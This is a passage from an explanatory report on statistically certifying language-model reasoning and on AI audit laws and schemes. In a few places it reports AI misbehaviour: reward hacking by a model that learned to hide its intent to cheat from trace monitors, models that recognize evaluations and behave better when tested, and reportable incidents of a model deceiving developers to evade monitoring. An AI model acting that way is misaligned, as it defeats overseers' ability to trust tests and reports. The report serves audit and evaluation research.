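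BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this sampler on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on insecure code. They identified about the same number on email addresses, but the sampler needed about 13 times as many runs of the model to match BEAVER.

The comparison puts sampling at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the sampler also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty. An ordinary statistical test would often do much better. The limit of 2,500 model runs per prompt allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 20 of them were toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method would put the probability of a toxic response above 17 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The 7.6-fold gain is therefore the advantage when no statistical error is allowed.

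BEAVER is also better at showing that violations are common than that they are rare. For the 4-billion-parameter model on toxicity, the average bounds on the probability of an acceptable response were 0.684 and 0.908. A gap of 22 points is far too wide to show that fewer than 1 percent of responses are toxic. Making the tolerance ten times smaller took five to seven times as many runs and narrowed the gap by only about 5 points. The responses were at most 32 tokens long. The search grows rapidly with length, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, so the method could not handle a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

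To make a claim about the whole distribution of prompts, the researchers counted the risky prompts and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval. For the 70-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 155 of 300 prompts were risky, which gives an interval from 45.9 to 57.4 percent. Only the lower end is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because the verifier could not classify another 120 prompts and the calculation counts them as not risky. If all 120 were risky, the total would be 275.

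The same approach could support a consistency claim. If the probability of "Yes" is between 0.7 and 0.8 for one form of the rain question and between 0.85 and 0.95 for another, the probabilities differ by at least 0.05. An examiner would then know that the model treats the two forms differently, without allowing for sampling error.

### Do answers follow their traces?

Wadhwa and colleagues also used the verifier to test whether a model's answers follow its reasoning traces. They took ten prompts for each of two tasks and drew 50 traces per prompt from two reasoning models. They then fixed each trace and calculated bounds on the answers that could come after it.

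| Task and model | Traces that looked safe | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Insecure code, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Insecure code, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |

A toxicity trace looked safe if it contained a decision to refuse the request, and a code trace looked safe if the code drafted in it passed the security check. "Risky" again means a probability of violation above 10 percent.

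In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft in the trace passed because it stopped just before the line that would be insecure, and the answer then added that line. The answer did not contradict the trace, so the 49 percent figure does not show that the model often reasons its way to secure code and then writes something else. An auditor who read only the trace would still miss the insecure line.

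The low toxicity figures may be too favourable. A refusal can take many forms, each with a small probability, so the verifier often could not classify the answer. For Qwen3, it left the answers that followed 291 of the 301 refusing traces unclassified and certified only one as safe. Even perfect agreement between answers and traces would not show that the traces were faithful, because a planted hint could have produced both.

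### Certifying the opening of a trace

A trace with a wrong answer often starts with several correct steps. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep the first steps of a trace while limiting the chance that they contain an error. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn almost any score into a statistical guarantee by comparing new cases with labelled ones.

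The method needs a tool that gives each step a risk score. The tool could be another model trained to spot mistakes, and it doesn't have to be accurate. For a threshold λ, the method keeps all the steps before the first one with a score above λ. It chooses λ as follows:

1. Collect n traces in which people, programs or other models have marked the errors.
2. For each possible threshold, count the traces whose kept opening contains a marked error. Call this number F.
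3. Choose the highest threshold for which (F + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the permitted risk.

With 199 labelled traces and a permitted risk of 5 percent, F can be at most 9. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the new trace. If its opening also contains an error at that threshold, there are at most 10 such traces among the 200. When all 200 come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new trace is one of the 10 is at most 5 percent. This condition, called exchangeability, applies to whole traces, so the steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way.

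In one of the paper's examples, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 cards. The first two steps of the trace correctly give the original total and the number of water cards left. The third step adds 14 to 90 without subtracting the 8 lost cards. Its score of 0.473 is above the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the first two steps. A model that continued from those two steps got the right answer.

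The gain over accepting or rejecting whole traces is modest so far. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the method kept 81.6 percent of steps at a permitted risk of 5 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for whole traces, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Cheung and colleagues describe their guarantee as marginal, which means that the 5 percent is an average over all the traces that might come up. Suppose 90 percent of traces concern arithmetic and 10 percent concern contracts. If the kept opening contains an error in 2 percent of the arithmetic traces and 32 percent of the contract traces, the average is

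0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05

The guarantee holds, but a lawyer who uses the system only for contracts gets an error almost a third of the time.

An empty opening also counts as free of errors, so if the method keeps nothing for half of the traces, the error rate among the rest can be as high as 10 percent without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of labelled traces, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient for as long as anyone uses it. A Clopper-Pearson bound on a separate sample would limit that risk. Solving the problem with contracts would require labelled traces about contracts.

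### When the judge makes mistakes

A simple program can compare "Yes" with "No", but longer answers usually need a judge, and examiners often use another language model. Suppose the model under test has a true failure rate R. If the judge flags a share t of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, the share of answers it flags is

f + (t − f)R

If a judge misses half of the failures and never flags a good answer, 300 trials without a flag show only that the failure rate is below 2 percent. If the judge instead catches every failure but wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers, a model that never fails would get about six flags in 300 trials. An examiner who counted those flags as failures would calculate an upper limit of nearly 4 percent on the failure rate.

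Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people label a small set of answers, which they use to estimate t and f. The judge then labels a much larger set of n answers. To certify a failure rate below α with 95 percent confidence, the share of flags in the larger set has to be below

q − 1.645 √( q(1 − q)/n + α²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ )

Here q = f + (t − f)α is the expected share of answers flagged when a model fails at exactly the rate α. The small set contains m₁ failures and m₀ good answers. The square root accounts for random variation in the flags and in the estimates of t and f.

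Suppose the aim is to certify a failure rate below 5 percent, using 1,000 answers labeled by people, 50 of which are failures, and another 10,000 labeled by the judge. If the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of good answers, it must flag fewer than about 8.0 percent of answers for the model to pass, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 3.5 percent. With the 1,000 human labels alone, a similar calculation would pass a model at about 3.9 percent, so adding the judge's labels makes the test weaker. When failures are rare, even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than correct ones. If the judge wrongly flags only 1 percent of good answers, a model can pass at about 4.2 percent, and using the judge is worthwhile.

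The human labels are also least informative when failures are rare. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, 1,000 human labels will include only about ten failures for estimating t. Feng and colleagues claim that their test controls the risk of certifying a bad model for any sample size, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and very small samples, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases.

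Another approach is to certify the judge. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this without setting aside any labelled examples for testing. Normally, a judge's results on its own training examples prove little, because training may have found a judge that fits them by luck. PAC-Bayes bounds allow for this by charging for complexity. If the changes that training made to the judge fit into b bits, training can have chosen among at most 2ᵇ judges. In a simplified version with no errors on n training examples, the bound at 95 percent confidence is

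error rate ≤ (b × ln 2 + ln 20)/n

For 80 bits and 792 examples, this bound on the error rate is about 7 percent. A test on 792 new examples without an error would give a bound of 0.4 percent, so reusing the training data makes the bound looser.

Lamb and colleagues use a more refined bound that allows for errors, and a training method whose result fits into 80 bits for one judge with 8 billion parameters. On a set of about 300,000 examples, they certified upper bounds of 17 to 23 percent on the error rates of five judges with up to 8 billion parameters. Judges trained with LoRA, a common method for adjusting a model, needed at least 0.8 million bits, and the upper bound on their error rates was 100 percent.

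These certificates cover the judges, not the models whose answers they judge. A model's true failure rate can differ from its share of flagged answers by as much as the judge's error rate. If a judge certified at a 17 percent error rate never flags a model's answers, the model could still fail almost 17 percent of the time.

### A certificate for one distribution

The main objection to statistical certificates is that they hold only for the distribution that supplied the trials. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested what happens when the questions change. Eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were. The system gave an answer if the stated confidence was above a threshold and otherwise passed the question to a person, aiming for an error rate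 of at most 20 percent among the answers it gave.

Shen took thresholds set on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20 percent error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The two that exceeded it most, both by around 30 points, had not qualified for a certificate on ARC-Challenge. Two of the five had qualified, and they exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. A model with a valid certificate for a 20 percent error rate on one test could therefore be wrong about 31 percent of the time on another.

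A distribution can also contain an unintended shortcut. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option would have passed any number of trials, and its certificate would have been valid for that distribution. After Shen shuffled the options, the program would have been right 24.8 percent of the time.

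Lamb and colleagues list what must stay the same between certification and use:

- the weights of the model that produces the responses
- the decoding procedure
- its system prompt
- the distribution of users' prompts.

A developer controls the first three but not what users ask. The developer can repeat the test after changing any of the three, and the evidence on drift between versions suggests doing so.

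A certificate still has some value after a limited change in users' questions. If no question is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the certified bound. When c is 2, a bound of 1 percent becomes 2 percent. But if questions about contracts made up 1 percent of the test and make up 30 percent of use, c is at least 30, and the same bound rises to at least 30 percent, which is too high to be useful. The certificate gives no bound for questions that could not have appeared in the test.

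Separate certificates for each subject would reduce this problem. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each of 20 subjects, an examiner needs 597 clean families per subject, or nearly 12,000 in total. With five questions per family, that is about 60,000 answers. This is practical for many systems, but it protects only against a change in the mix of subjects, not against a change in the questions within a subject.

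Someone who searches for failures can find more of them than random sampling would, as Fluri and colleagues did with a chess program. A certificate can cover hostile prompts, as in the work of Wadhwa and colleagues, but only those that the examiner's program can generate. If an attacker invents a new kind of prompt, it falls outside the certified distribution, and a single success may be enough for the attacker's purpose.

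Drawing trials from real conversations brings the test closer to actual use. But users rarely ask the same question in five equivalent forms, so to test consistency the examiner has to write the other four or have a program do it. If a program writes them, the certificate also depends on how it rewords questions, and a model may handle the program's tidy contrapositives better than the ones people write.

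## What audits and certification schemes establish today

None of the main laws and standards on AI audits requires anyone to test whether a system reasons by consistent rules. Most concern the procedures of the company that builds the system. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, three state laws from 2026, and the accord six AI companies signed at the White House that September.

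| Scheme | Object of the examination | Examiner | Access | Closest it comes to the system's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, security and documentation | Usually the provider itself | An outside body, where there is one, gets documents and data, and the model only as a last resort | A right to an explanation of some decisions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | A certification body | Records and staff | Nothing specific |
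| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Risks of a system, and the controls it needs to comply with state law | Private auditors | Whatever the client agrees to | Nothing specific |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act | A third party that the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The risk that a model evades oversight |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Monitoring of models' alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend |

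### Consistent performance in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. The requirement covers consistency over time, not between equivalent questions. GPT-5.4-mini failed two fifths of Gu and Chen's question families, and if it kept failing the same ones throughout its lifecycle, its performance would still be consistent in this sense.

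The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. An examiner could take this to include contradictory answers, but the article gives no test or threshold. Another article lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role, but does not require anyone to show that the explanation is faithful.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from the EU AI Act, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Once those duties apply, providers will assess their own systems for most high-risk uses. Outside bodies will be involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already require outside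 assessment. These bodies can demand access to the trained model only if other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organization manages AI rather than the model itself. To earn the certificate, an organization must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. It could do all this without anyone testing whether its model answers equivalent questions consistently. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that there are concerns about their independence and rigour. The new standard may help buyers tell these firms apart, but a firm competent to audit management may not be competent to test how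 a model reasons.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", private auditors that a state agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing these organizations. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so it could propose to test families of equivalent questions and report a bound on the failure rate, but the law does not require this.

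The law also does not require anyone to hire such an organization, and it creates no right of access to a model. Designation is not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone later sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to join a public registry before they can sell audits of the controls that state law requires, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also includes a general ban on relationships that would impair their independence.

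BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that SB 813 could favour particular methods before the field has matured. The objection has some force, because the published tests of consistency differ on whether answers must be right or only match each other, and an early choice between them could be hard to undo. However, an agency that lets applicants propose their own methods does not have to settle on one.

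In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that makes audits compulsory for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

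The auditor examines whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. The auditor must describe the company's internal controls and any material deviations from the requirements. The section does not require consistent reasoning, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the company's model constantly contradicted itself.

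The auditor has broad access to documents, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. However, the company may require the auditor to read materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the weights. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

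One part of the Illinois act requires companies to report certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this could lead an examiner to look at the model's reasoning. To decide whether a false statement was deception or an ordinary mistake, someone has to work out what produced it, and a faithful trace of the model's reasoning would be useful evidence.

### The White House accord

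The accord of September 29, 2026 is one page long. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who does the same, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and it does not name the auditors or set a technical standard for their tests.

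Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord defines neither who may audit nor what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Nothing in the accord rules out her example of an auditor that assesses controls it helped to design.

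Without published criteria, outsiders also can't judge what a favourable report is worth. The federal government had already created this problem in August, when it kept its framework for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### How aviation treats learned components

Aviation shows how a learned component could be certified when its specification is narrow. Regulators require catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than one per billion flight hours. Testing alone could not show this, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic, and they combine tests with evidence about how each part was developed.

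EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, extended this approach to machine learning in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. An applicant has to do the following, among other things:

1. Define the conditions in which the component will operate.
2. Show that the training and test data represent those conditions.
3. Show that the trained model is stable under small changes to its input and robust in adverse conditions.
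4. Verify the model again once it is in the form that will run on the aircraft.

The fourth step addresses the difference between the network a verifier analyzes and the one that runs, which Szász and colleagues exploited. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so a new version needs new evidence.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the rules for ordinary airborne software, lets a developer replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal analysis might be used for a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They examined two kinds of property: small changes in the sensor readings should not change the estimate much, and stronger signs of wear should not increase it. Like consistency, the second property is checked by comparing two runs of the network.

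But a bearing has a known set of sensors, and "more wear" has a numerical meaning. Nobody has defined a general chatbot's operating conditions that precisely, and its users can type anything. EASA's approach would be easier to apply to a model with one narrow job, such as sorting maintenance reports into fixed categories. Even then, the applicant would have to show that rewording a report doesn't change its category, a requirement that can't be expressed as a simple numerical limit.

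### What an auditor can check with each kind of access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The higher levels move towards continuous auditing that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries.

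The levels do not specify which property to examine. A Level 4 audit of a company's security would establish nothing about its model's logic. For a claim about reasoning, the kind of access matters as much as the level:

| Access | What an auditor can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether equivalent questions get matching answers, and how often they don't | Why an answer changed |
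| Full reasoning traces | Whether each step follows, and whether traces mention a planted hint | Whether the written steps led to the answer |
| Weights | Exact probabilities, the effect of changing a circuit, and whether the served model is the audited one | A full account of how a large model reasons |
| Training records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what changed between versions | How the trained model will behave |

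An auditor can issue a statistical certificate of a system's consistency from its outputs alone, as long as the auditor knows that users get the same version, settings and system prompt that were tested.

Auditors also need training records to interpret a model's reasoning traces. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. An auditor who sees traces with no sign of cheating therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model to produce them. The auditor can't learn this from the traces and is unlikely to learn it from the weights.

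Evaluators also have limited time with a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators need. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often takes at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four and had to narrow its assessment.

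Rushed access weakens investigations of why a model behaves as it does more than it weakens certificates that rest on a fixed program of trials. Those four business days spanned six calendar days, long enough for about 518,000 automated trials at one per second. If none failed, the failure rate would be below about six in a million. But four business days is too short for an evaluator to work out which questions to ask, notice a strange result and design a further test to explain it.

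### From the test to actual use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. This is partly because users ask questions that differ from those in the tests, and developers change their models. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

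In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher likelihood 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit.

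The 13 percent could understate how often Claude noticed a test, because a model may notice without mentioning it. The 83 percent could overstate the problem, because a model that can identify tests when asked may not otherwise consider the question. Developers have since replaced the models behind both figures. More recent evidence doesn't include rates but suggests greater awareness. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that models recognize their situation so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

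Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour, but then it can matter a great deal. Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test and fails 5 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, the measured failure rate will be

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If it never mistakes real use for a test, users will see a rate of 5 percent. More trials would not help, because they would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The certificate would hold for prompts that look like tests, and most users would not realize that this was the condition.

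In consistency tests, this problem most likely comes from differences in effort rather than deceit. Five tidy questions about rain look like an exam, and training on exam questions could lead a model to reason more carefully about them than about the same inference in a long email. An examiner can hide equivalent questions in ordinary-looking requests and compare the failure rates. An examiner with access to the weights can also suppress network activity that seems to represent "this is a test". When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

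Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. If he is right, a model that behaves better in tests is probably responding to cues from its training rather than trying to get past the examiner. The measured rate would still be wrong, but examiners would not have to deal with a model that adapts to evade each new method.

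### The case for licensed private auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues for separating the facts about AI systems from the politics of regulating them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have made a similar proposal. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarizes the model before criticizing it:

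1. The government sets standards for outcomes.
2. It licenses private organizations to verify that developers meet them.
3. Developers who choose to take part, and pass, get some protection from lawsuits.

An organization that fails to uphold the standards can lose its license. Private auditors can also specialize and change their methods quickly, while a regulation that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, as National Law Review points out. This argument applies particularly well to tests of reasoning, since a legal code that had specified GSM8K in 2024 would now require testing models on problems that small commercial ones almost always solve. Competition might also improve the tests if developers had a reason to prefer a more demanding auditor.

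Scholl thinks auditors of AI systems have an incentive to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but this did not make them strict, because a strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for a lenient one were years away and too small to threaten its survival. Scholl expects AI auditors to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost.

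Shopping for an auditor can do damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 percent chance of passing a certain unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer who can try all three and publish only the best result gets a pass with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

If the state chose the auditor, the probability would stay at 20 percent. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they start would also help.

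Some evidence of the pressure Scholl describes already exists. METR, which evaluates models before release, has disclosed that its access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, although it does not otherwise take payment from them. NPR also reports that Accenture, whose staff will be embedded at Anthropic as evaluators with employee-like access, separately works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, describes evaluators who feel they have to be careful so that companies let them back in.

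None of this shows that an evaluator has changed a finding. The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, since outsiders can rerun a consistency test on a public model in an afternoon, but most investors could not check a bundle of mortgages. The comparison works best for audits that outsiders can't repeat, such as tests of unreleased models and reviews of internal records. These are also the audits that Illinois and the White House accord rely on.

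Several proposals would change who pays auditors or who chooses them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Another option is to assign auditors at random, but Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could send auditors models with known faults and give more work to those that find them. Auditors would then compete on detection instead of price.

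### What California's experts recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to consider, among other things, whether California should set standards for an adequate audit. He released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, 2026. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, and the report unsurprisingly favours licensing, but it also responds to the main criticism of her idea. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that the state license verification organizations, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

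On this account, an adequate audit is independent and continuous. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. Auditors would also turn the state's standards for safety, security and transparency into test procedures. The main changes from SB 813 are that audits would be compulsory for developers of advanced models and that the state, rather than each auditor, would set the baseline.

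The recommendations have no legal force. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7 and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. If a law passes, the state will still have to write the standards. A compulsory audit would cover consistent reasoning only if the law or the standards required it, defined which questions count as equivalent, and limited how often the answers to them may differ.
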